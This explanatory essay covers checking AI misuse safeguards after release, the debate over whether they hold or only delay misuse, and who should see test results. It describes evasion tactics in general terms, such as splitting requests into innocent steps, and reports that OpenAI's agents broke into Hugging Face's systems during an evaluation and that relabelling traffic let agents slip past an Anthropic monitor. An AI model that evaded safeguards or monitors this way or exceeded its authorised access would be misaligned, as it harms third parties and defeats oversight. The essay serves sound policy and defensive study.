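# Checking after release that AI safeguards still prevent misuse, and who should see the results

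## What safeguards do, and why a test at launch is not enough

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The skills that let it repair software or help develop a vaccine can also help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to keep users from obtaining harmful help. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the policy research organisation GovAI, sorts current practice into changes to the model itself (filtering its training data, training it to refuse), controls on the service people use to reach it (monitoring and access limits), and evaluations that inform the decision to release it. Developers publish much of what they find before release in a system card, a long technical document that accompanies the model. Those findings describe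 the configuration tested at that time, but the misuse they concern happens after release.

### What happens to a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a model to turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. The model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it on examples of refusals and rewarded it for answers that human or automated graders preferred. This stops most people who ask bluntly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports harmless responses to about 97% of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, with no other safeguard running. But *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying capability. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, may reword the request, split it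 into steps or hide it in some other context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI uses for testing, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Classifiers catch some of what refusal training misses. They are smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and block or flag those that look harmful. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, released to the general public with extra safeguards, and its cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a classifier that uses very little compute, screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model trained for the job, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Testers at the firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours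 trying to get ransomware past a close copy of this system and failed. They found that it detected the broader pattern once enough pieces appeared together, which suggests that an attacker would try to keep the pieces apart. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a language model prompted to act as a classifier can miss a task that an attacker splits into innocent-looking steps or spreads over several accounts.

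When Fable 5's classifiers fire, the system usually hands the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and tells the user. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for an earlier coding model. Fallback makes a mistaken block less disruptive, and Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It also limits an attacker to the help the weaker model would give. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But in Anthropic's own capability tests, which started from known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 built a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

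Some harmful requests will get through all of these safeguards, and later review is meant to find them. Logs can reveal patterns that don't appear in any single request. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. Keeping these logs takes away some privacy, and human reviewers are slow. If an attacker already has a working exploit, a reviewer who reads the log days later can only limit what happens next.

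The next step is often to restrict the account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and it may limit access to its programming interface (API) while it reviews suspicious activity. For violations that warrant a ban, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts, trying to stop the user from opening new ones, and allowing appeals. A ban makes repeated misuse harder, but it does little against someone who needed only one good answer or has a supply of fresh accounts.

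Identity checks determine who gets the less restricted version. OpenAI considers identity, intended use and risk before admitting anyone to Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cyber work. Individual members must, among other things, verify their identity and use hardware security keys. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Such checks keep out anonymous attackers but are weaker against stolen logins and dishonest employees of approved organisations, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding monitoring and security requirements for privileged users.

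Developers use several of these layers because each one misses some misuse. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence in depth. Multiplying the layers' miss rates somewhat overstates the protection, because the same trick can beat more than one layer. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% gets past both when they fail independently, but 10% does when the same tricks beat both. Almost all of the layers also depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can run it without a classifier, log or account, and can train it to stop refusing.

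### What a test measures

A pre-mitigation test runs a model without its safeguards and shows what an attacker would gain by getting past them all. A post-mitigation test runs the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, illustrate the difference. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 reached full control of code execution on more than half of 41 targets. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs at the same tasks, after an average of 27 turns. However, ExploitBench measures skill and includes no attempts to fool the safeguards' classifiers.

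Many tests fall between these two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results for the model with its refusal training but without the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production, and notes that they measure only one layer. Readers can conclude little from a refusal rate unless they know which safeguards were on.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic describes it as letting a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one task or a few, and the attacker has to start again for the next. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because they allow large-scale harm without repeated effort.

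Red teams do much of the searching. Their job is to defeat safeguards so that developers can fix the weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, and OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists both among the company's collaborators. AISI's red team got Fable 5 to answer single cyberattack questions within hours of gaining access, and was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

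Two rates summarise how a classifier performs. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it fails to catch, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The counts below are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%, and the false positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even with rates this low, 198 of the 293 blocked requests, about two in three, were harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. A stricter setting would catch some of the five missed requests but block more of the harmless ones. In a test, the developer can fill in the whole table because the testers know which requests they wrote to be harmful, but in real use nobody tells the developer which harmful requests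 got through.

A miss rate per request also understates how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers using prompt injection, inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards, succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that result, because the chance of all ten failing would be 0.93^10, or roughly 0.48. Real tries are not independent, since attackers learn from each failure.

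### Why a launch result expires

Once released, a model faces far more attackers than any developer can hire. Before Fable 5 came out, a public bug bounty (a contest that pays for successful attacks) drew about 100,000 attempts on a very similar set of defences, which Anthropic says amounts to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. A thousand people could match that in an evening by spending an hour each. Contestants also had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic expected its classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but the product stays on sale for months.

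People can usually copy a jailbreak without the skill it may have taken to find it. The outside firm Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a method for exploiting a Firefox flaw to the launch version of the safeguards. If it had posted its prompts and software online, the next person might have needed only minutes. Knowing this, OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models and keeps a round-the-clock team to respond to new ones, and Anthropic has promised to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. These measures depend on the developer hearing about a technique, and attackers who profit from one have good reason to keep it among themselves.

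Safeguards also change, often within weeks. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results in one set of safety tests a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates classifier settings on a different schedule from its models. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology requests at launch, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then the fallback model had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which also changed the limit on what a blocked user could still obtain. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research requests. The June figures no longer describe the system, though the update may well have been an improvement on every count.

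New products have the same effect. OpenAI published its system card for Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month it had added appendices for two more models and for dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works unattended for hours gives an attacker opportunities that a chat window does not, so testing safeguards in the chat window cannot show that they work in the agent.

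When a more capable model is released, each safeguard failure can give an attacker more help, even if the safeguards work as well as before. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for a Firefox exploit and its safeguards miss 2% of them, so 20 get through. At the success rates in Anthropic's capability tests, Opus 4.8 would turn those 20 into about two working exploits, and Mythos 5 into about 18. The test left out some of the browser's own defences, so both models would do worse in real attacks. A miss rate that was tolerable for one model can therefore be much too high for the next. Safeguards also change between models, because probes generally need retraining for each new version and policies shift. For example, Fable 5.1, a stronger successor released in September, permits some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 blocked.

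### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When a developer says its safeguards work, it may mean only that they are running, and even that is worth checking. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cyber evaluation. No user had asked for this, so it was not misuse in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's production safeguards were off at the time as part of its testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, their low miss rate was no help while they were off. Each product also needs a separate check, since OpenAI, for example, applies different cyber safeguards in its API and in Codex, its coding tool.

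Attack tests and the two rates above measure whether a running safeguard blocks what it should, which depends on what the developer's policy allows. The same answer to the same request to find flaws in a piece of software might count as a miss under Fable 5's policy and as correct behaviour under Fable 5.1's. Miss rates can therefore be compared only if the policies behind them are comparable.

It is harder to tell whether blocking reduces harm in the world. That depends on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with existing tools. A blocked attacker may give up, or may take the same request to a model with downloadable weights. In late 2025, the best of those models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Safeguards can also block defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some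 legitimate security work at first, and if a defender doesn't find a flaw in time, others can still exploit it. Bengio and colleagues see important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. They attribute these gaps partly to how fast models change, which makes it hard for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

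## Two views on whether safeguards can be shown to hold

Neither side expects a frontier model to withstand every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness "probably impossible", and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, sees "no foolproof way" to keep people from doing harm with AI models. They disagree about what to do next. Anthropic and researchers at AISI, among others, think a developer can keep the risk from a model acceptably low if it keeps testing and responds quickly to what it finds. Schneier and others think safeguards only delay misuse, and that people should use the delay to prepare for attackers who have the models' abilities.

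### Fixing weaknesses before attackers can use them

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at AISI, give the fullest version of the argument for continued testing in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer that has set a limit on the harm it will accept from a model, such as an expected number of deaths per year. A red team attacks the safeguards before release, and the developer releases the model only if the results imply a risk below the limit. The red team keeps testing for as long as the model is on sale. It looks for new techniques where an attacker would, including on social media and black markets, and has money to buy them. If the estimated risk starts to approach the limit, the developer has a fixed time, one month in the example, to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

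This can work because an attacker with little expertise may need months of further work after finding a jailbreak to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to notice the jailbreak and respond within that time. If the attack takes 12 weeks and the response takes four, the developer has eight weeks to notice. Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative inputs, risk took three months to reach the limit, so a developer that restricted access within a month would have stayed under it.

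If the attack takes three days, a one-month response is too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks that fast as an open question and say their argument is also hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. The argument therefore suits a long project, such as making a biological weapon, better than a request for a single working exploit.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues for the same continued testing after release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also aims for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that misuse risk is "tolerably low".

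Anthropic's goal is for it and its partners to find major jailbreaks before malicious users do, and it invites outside researchers to report them. Its classifiers also have what it calls a safety margin, meaning that they deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but look a little like harmful ones. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary then unblocks only some of these harmless requests. Anthropic says this happened in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more routine coding and debugging. The speed is encouraging, but a US government order kept Fable 5 offline for most of that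 period, and attackers could not use the technique on it during that time.

People who reason this way can accept that minor jailbreaks will keep appearing. Under a severity scale that Anthropic has drafted with partner companies, a jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to what attackers can do with their existing tools, works on more tasks, needs less effort to use or is easier to obtain. Anthropic may raise the score if nobody can fix the weakness soon. In that case, a developer with a one-month deadline would have little choice but to restrict the model.

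### Why some weaknesses always remain

Developers can't write a rule for every harmful request, so they use examples to train classifiers and the model's own refusals. This training produces a boundary between what the system allows and what it blocks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that this boundary is only approximate. Better examples make it more accurate, but some harmful requests will differ enough from all of them to be allowed.

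A red team can't check the whole boundary either. Even if every request were 20 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there would be 10^60 possible requests. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber what any team could try. Testers have to sample, and an attacker may try requests they didn't.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) proves, under assumptions from cryptography, that there are language models for which an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. It also identifies a setting in which filtering the model's answers is computationally intractable. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that Fable 5 or Astra is one of them. It also covers only filters, so a later review of the logs might still catch the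 attacker.

A developer can't promise zero failures, as Anthropic concedes, but weaknesses may still be hard to find. CNAS considers all models vulnerable in principle, yet thinks developers can strengthen their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum.

### Buying time

A better reason to think that safeguards only delay misuse is that attackers can switch to other models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the most advanced model of the day from any fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. The fixed level matters for misuse, and the cost of matching it falls quickly once somebody has reached it, even though the cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising.

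*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3 as an early example of how training a capable model becomes cheaper and more common. Training GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained a model using more computing power than GPT-3 required. As the number of developers grows, it becomes more likely that one will release a capable model with weak safeguards or none.

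*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Attackers may not have to wait for a better model. Schneier stresses the importance of the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and controls how the model is used. He reports that a Prague company used a much smaller model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos that outsiders could verify.

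If an open-weight model matches Fable 5's hacking skills after nine months, even safeguards that never fail will have kept those skills from attackers for only nine months. Nothing Anthropic does to its own model can lengthen that period. Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She favours modest steps to lengthen it, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, but opposes trying to restrict an ability forever, because enforcement would have to reach ever smaller developers and would still fail.

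Bernardi and colleagues describe how a society could use the time. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops an AI system, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Safeguards act on the first two steps, and Bernardi and colleagues want more work on the other three. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to sensitive information. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to spot such emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen information is less useful. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they suggest, among other things, AI tools that find and repair flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the power grid. Most of these measures help no matter which model the attacker used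 or whether anyone noticed the jailbreak.

Toner suggests similar measures for biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also recommends building resilience, on the grounds that other measures will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

Developers can help by giving defenders the better models first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes promoting wide access for defenders while a model's cyber abilities are modest, and concentrating on mature and critical defenders as those abilities grow. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, which widens access gradually so that others have time to adapt. Defenders gain if the strongest models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly holds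 that open releases also give defenders the model, but reduce risk only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and attackers get hold of them.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, find early-access programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the capacity to defend themselves, whatever model they have. They are still fairly optimistic about resilience, because defenders adopted earlier automated programs for finding software flaws as core tools. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, but defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. The change was rough at first, when 15-year-olds could bring down major online shops. Software threats are also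 easier to defend against than biological ones, because a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day and nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

### How each side answers the other

Advocates of continued testing can reply that resilience depends on safeguards. Without them, attackers would get each new ability on release day, leaving society no buffer in which to prepare. Preparation is also slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming. Toner admits that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to avoid catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues think a developer can account for both safeguards and resilience in one estimate of risk. For example, the estimate can include how much a hardened power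 grid lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage if it does.

But that estimate covers only one model. Clymer and colleagues measure the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, and Anthropic's severity scale also compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. As rival models catch up, each jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do, so the developer's figure can fall while the total danger rises. The developer may be right that its model stays under the limit, but a hospital still has to defend itself against all the models attackers can use.

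Many security practitioners also object that restrictions hurt defenders. CyberScoop reported that dozens of them signed an open letter calling for Fable 5's return after it went offline. One signatory, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, argues that attackers carried on with other capable models. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* likewise argues that adversaries have alternatives, while defenders can no longer work at the pace they need. But defenders can use the alternatives too, so they lose much only if Fable 5 is much better, and in that case keeping it from attackers is worth something. The objection is strongest where only defenders follow the rules, for instance when a company's lawyers won't let it use a foreign model.

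### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would go away if people knew how fast attackers find weaknesses. According to CNAS, more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on Anthropic's defences had produced no universal jailbreak by January 2026, and three months later AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The models and methods of attack differed, and AISI's testers are more skilled than most criminals, so a developer can't tell from either figure how long it has before attackers find a weakness. CNAS thinks the advantage has moved back and forth between attackers and defenders.

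Developers also don't know how much misuse they miss. In June 2026 Anthropic reviewed recent use of its model and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content, according to SecurityWeek. This could mean either that there was no such misuse or that it looked ordinary enough for the review to miss. In the 12-week example above, a jailbreak that stays private for nine weeks defeats a developer that needs four weeks to respond.

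It is also unclear whether safeguards improve as fast as models do. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. But the Singapore Consensus warns of models that beat PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks and have safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. Better models may shorten the work that remains after a jailbreak. Schneier observes that Fable 5 needs much less expertise and detailed prompting from its user. If a stronger model cuts a 12-week attack to three weeks, a developer that learns of the jailbreak on the first day but takes four weeks to respond will be too late.

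## Who should see exact results: the public, governments or independent auditors

The developer of a frontier model holds most of the evidence on whether its safeguards work. It knows how long its red teams needed to find each jailbreak, which topics its classifiers miss most often and which weaknesses it has yet to fix. Outsiders learn what the law requires it to report and whatever else it chooses to tell them. Few people want every detail made public, since some of it would help attackers, but there is disagreement about who should see the exact figures. Some people want developers to publish them. Others would send them to approved government bodies and give the public a minimum of information. Still others would let independent auditors see everything and publish their conclusions.

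### The case for publishing

Customers comparing two models, researchers who doubt a company's claim and governments with no testing body of their own can usually rely only on public documents. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what leading developers had disclosed by early 2025. On chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Meta said only that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" from its Llama 3.1 model, and readers could not tell whether it had tested with or without safeguards. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no rate. OpenAI published scores for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Outsiders can dispute a score by repeating the test or criticising its questions, but they have little way to check a statement like Meta's.

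Publishing exact results also gives developers a reason to compete on safeguards. If nobody can see miss rates, a company that spends little on safeguards can make the same claims as one that spends a lot, and buyers can't reward the more careful company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for audits, but it applies at least as well to published figures. An independent panel grades AI companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such a panel can compare how well safeguards hold only if the companies publish comparable results.

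Countries other than the UK and the US may have the most to gain from seeing exact results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each serve one government, but people everywhere use the models and face attackers who use them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the public combined results from two years of testing. These show where the field is heading, but a health ministry deciding whether its hospitals may use a particular model needs results for that model.

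### Exact figures for governments, a minimum for everyone else

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI accept that some results are too sensitive to publish. They want the law to make developers disclose dangerous abilities, measured both with and without safeguards, to approved government bodies.

They ask for both because either test alone can mislead. A pre-mitigation test needs a version of the model that refuses nothing. Developers often train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it to be useful, so they may have to build this "helpful-only" version specially. Besides using jailbreaks, attackers might get the same unrestricted help by fine-tuning the model (giving it further training, which some developers offer as a service) or by stealing the weights. Suppose the test shows that the model could help make a chemical weapon. A regulator then knows that the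 weights should stay private, but not whether the developer can safely offer the model through a monitored service. Now suppose the regulator sees only a post-mitigation test, in which the model refused 99% of dangerous requests. It can't tell whether the other 1% matter, or how bad a theft of the weights would be. With both results it can choose among four cases:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
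|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe behind an API, with well-protected weights and strict limits on fine-tuning | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

Developers can easily overlook a model that lacks dangerous abilities but often complies with harmful requests. A developer that finds no dangerous abilities already has a sound safety case, but Bowen and colleagues argue that if it stops testing, it will know nothing about the safeguards it will need for its next model. They also want tests of how easily an attacker can get round the safeguards, especially for models with dangerous abilities. They concede that all these results are lower bounds on the danger, because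 a better prompt may bring out more ability and a new jailbreak may get more harmful answers. They advise policymakers to leave a margin for this.

To illustrate the idea, they tested four models from 2024: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a proxy they used scores on WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These are close enough to dangerous knowledge to be informative but harmless enough that the models almost never refused. The two OpenAI models got 70–75% right, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests of the kind a weapon-maker might send, and a safety classifier flagged 39 of them as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these 39, and the other three with 10–15%.

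A later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), applied limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which it calls arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeded both, while o1 exceeded only the accuracy limit, so it looked suitable for release behind an API if OpenAI kept the weights secure. Claude and Gemini stayed under both. If the accuracy limit were 80%, all four models would fall below it, but GPT-4o's compliance would still be a warning about later models.

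The figures are too rough to rank the models. With 39 requests, the gap between 10% and 15% is about two answers, and GPT-4o's true rate on requests like these could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. A multiple-choice exam is also a weak measure of a model's ability to help make a weapon. But the example shows why a regulator would want both numbers, since o1 and GPT-4o had nearly the same chemistry score and warranted different decisions.

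Under the proposal, government bodies such as AISI would receive the full methods and results in confidence and write public summaries for developers to include in their system cards. The agencies would also get access to the version of the model without safeguards, to check the company's results with their own tests. In early 2025, even government testers mostly saw only the version with safeguards. If a developer builds a helpful-only model for this purpose, it creates something new for thieves to steal, but Bowen and colleagues think strict access rules can manage the risk.

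The public minimum is a threshold report, in which the company says whether its model has crossed a stated level of dangerous ability but withholds the exact score. In their summary, Bowen and colleagues add that companies should consider publishing raw scores too. A threshold report shows how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, but not whether the safeguards hold. The agencies' summaries could provide that information, though each agency would decide how much to reveal. A better minimum would also include a threshold for safeguards, such as whether a skilled red team needed more than 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

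An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), would divide the information among more recipients, namely governments, independent experts and other developers, but not the general public. Only governments would receive details of a model's training, data and planned uses. All three groups would receive safety test results, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards, though a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Reports to experts and other developers could leave out the company's name, while governments with good information security would see it.

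This division keeps trade secrets from competitors. More people would see the weaknesses found through a company's bug bounty than would see its training methods. Rivals could then fix the same weaknesses in their own systems, but each additional recipient gives attackers another possible source for the findings. Kolt and colleagues list interception and misuse by intended recipients among the risks of their scheme.

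Kolt and colleagues also say that before a government body receives such reports, it should be able to protect and understand the information, have the resources and legal authority to act on it, and be impartial. They admit that governments will need time and talent to build this capacity. An agency with nobody to analyse the exact figures it receives would not be much of a check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem about a framework in which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's staffing.

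### Auditors who see the evidence and publish conclusions

Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can give people good reason to trust a developer. They argue that many details should stay confidential and that readers need expertise to interpret the rest. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about companies that certify their own products. They propose audits in which independent experts get deep, secure access to non-public information, check the company's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

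They would have private organisations do most of this work. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that a single institution in charge of all oversight would have too much power. Governments would still set standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, as they do with auditors of company accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that a government could start testing sooner than a new market of private assessors could, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

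Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, depending on how deeply the auditor investigates. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing the model through an API, can switch its safety classifiers on and off, and take most of the company's statements on trust. This might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, they spend months, interview staff, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then catch a company that had reported only its best results. This might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels involve lasting access at a cost of several million dollars a year and aim to detect deliberate deception, but neither was feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers and the second level soon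 for the leading ones. In the near term, therefore, a favourable audit would not rule out fraud.

Auditors can find faults that a company's own figures leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. It describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one person from METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from the coding tool Claude Code. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label, so that it avoided the monitor. A miss rate calculated from the traffic that reached the monitor would have left out everything that went around it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific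 knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

That monitor watched Anthropic's own agents, and Charnock and colleagues limit their detailed proposals to such internal uses of AI. A monitor for misuse by customers could still have the same kind of fault, and an auditor would need similar access to find it. But external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

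The auditors' conclusions also have to reach the public in a useful form. Auditors could publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with supporting evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the auditors would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The auditors would report serious or unresolved problems to the developer's board. As the practice matures, they would also report them to a government body if the board failed to act.

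Current practice gives developers more control than this. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access and proposed narrow grounds for redaction. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised employee-like access. Most risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a developer that expects a bad review can often decline one.

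Another weakness is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings and want research on other ways to pay auditors. They also want each audit conclusion to expire when the developer makes a material change to the system it covers.

### What Anthropic published in 2025 and what it withheld

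Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes defences against people who want a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says the public version leaves out parts of the internal one because the full text contains proprietary information, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that may change. The omissions include details of Anthropic's threat models (its accounts of how someone might use AI to make and deploy a weapon), which it keeps inside the company. Anthropic also withholds, for confidentiality, its explanation of how the standard applies to models that run in a partner's systems.

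Anthropic still published many exact figures. Its classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, the test collection that includes the chemistry set above. They blocked 72.3% of the questions in a virology test and all of those from an internal trial on planning a biological attack. They also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. In an earlier public contest, 339 people got past a previous set of classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four each took at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic said it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days, and expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

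Because Anthropic published that last estimate, outsiders can argue with it. One day in five to ten is between 37 and 73 days a year. Anthropic's defence assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so gaps of about a day are of limited use. Someone who thinks an attacker could get a good plan in one sitting and carry it out alone will find the figure alarming, and Anthropic says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. If Anthropic had said only that its safeguards were adequate, readers could not have seen how much depended on its assumption about how many answers an attacker needs.

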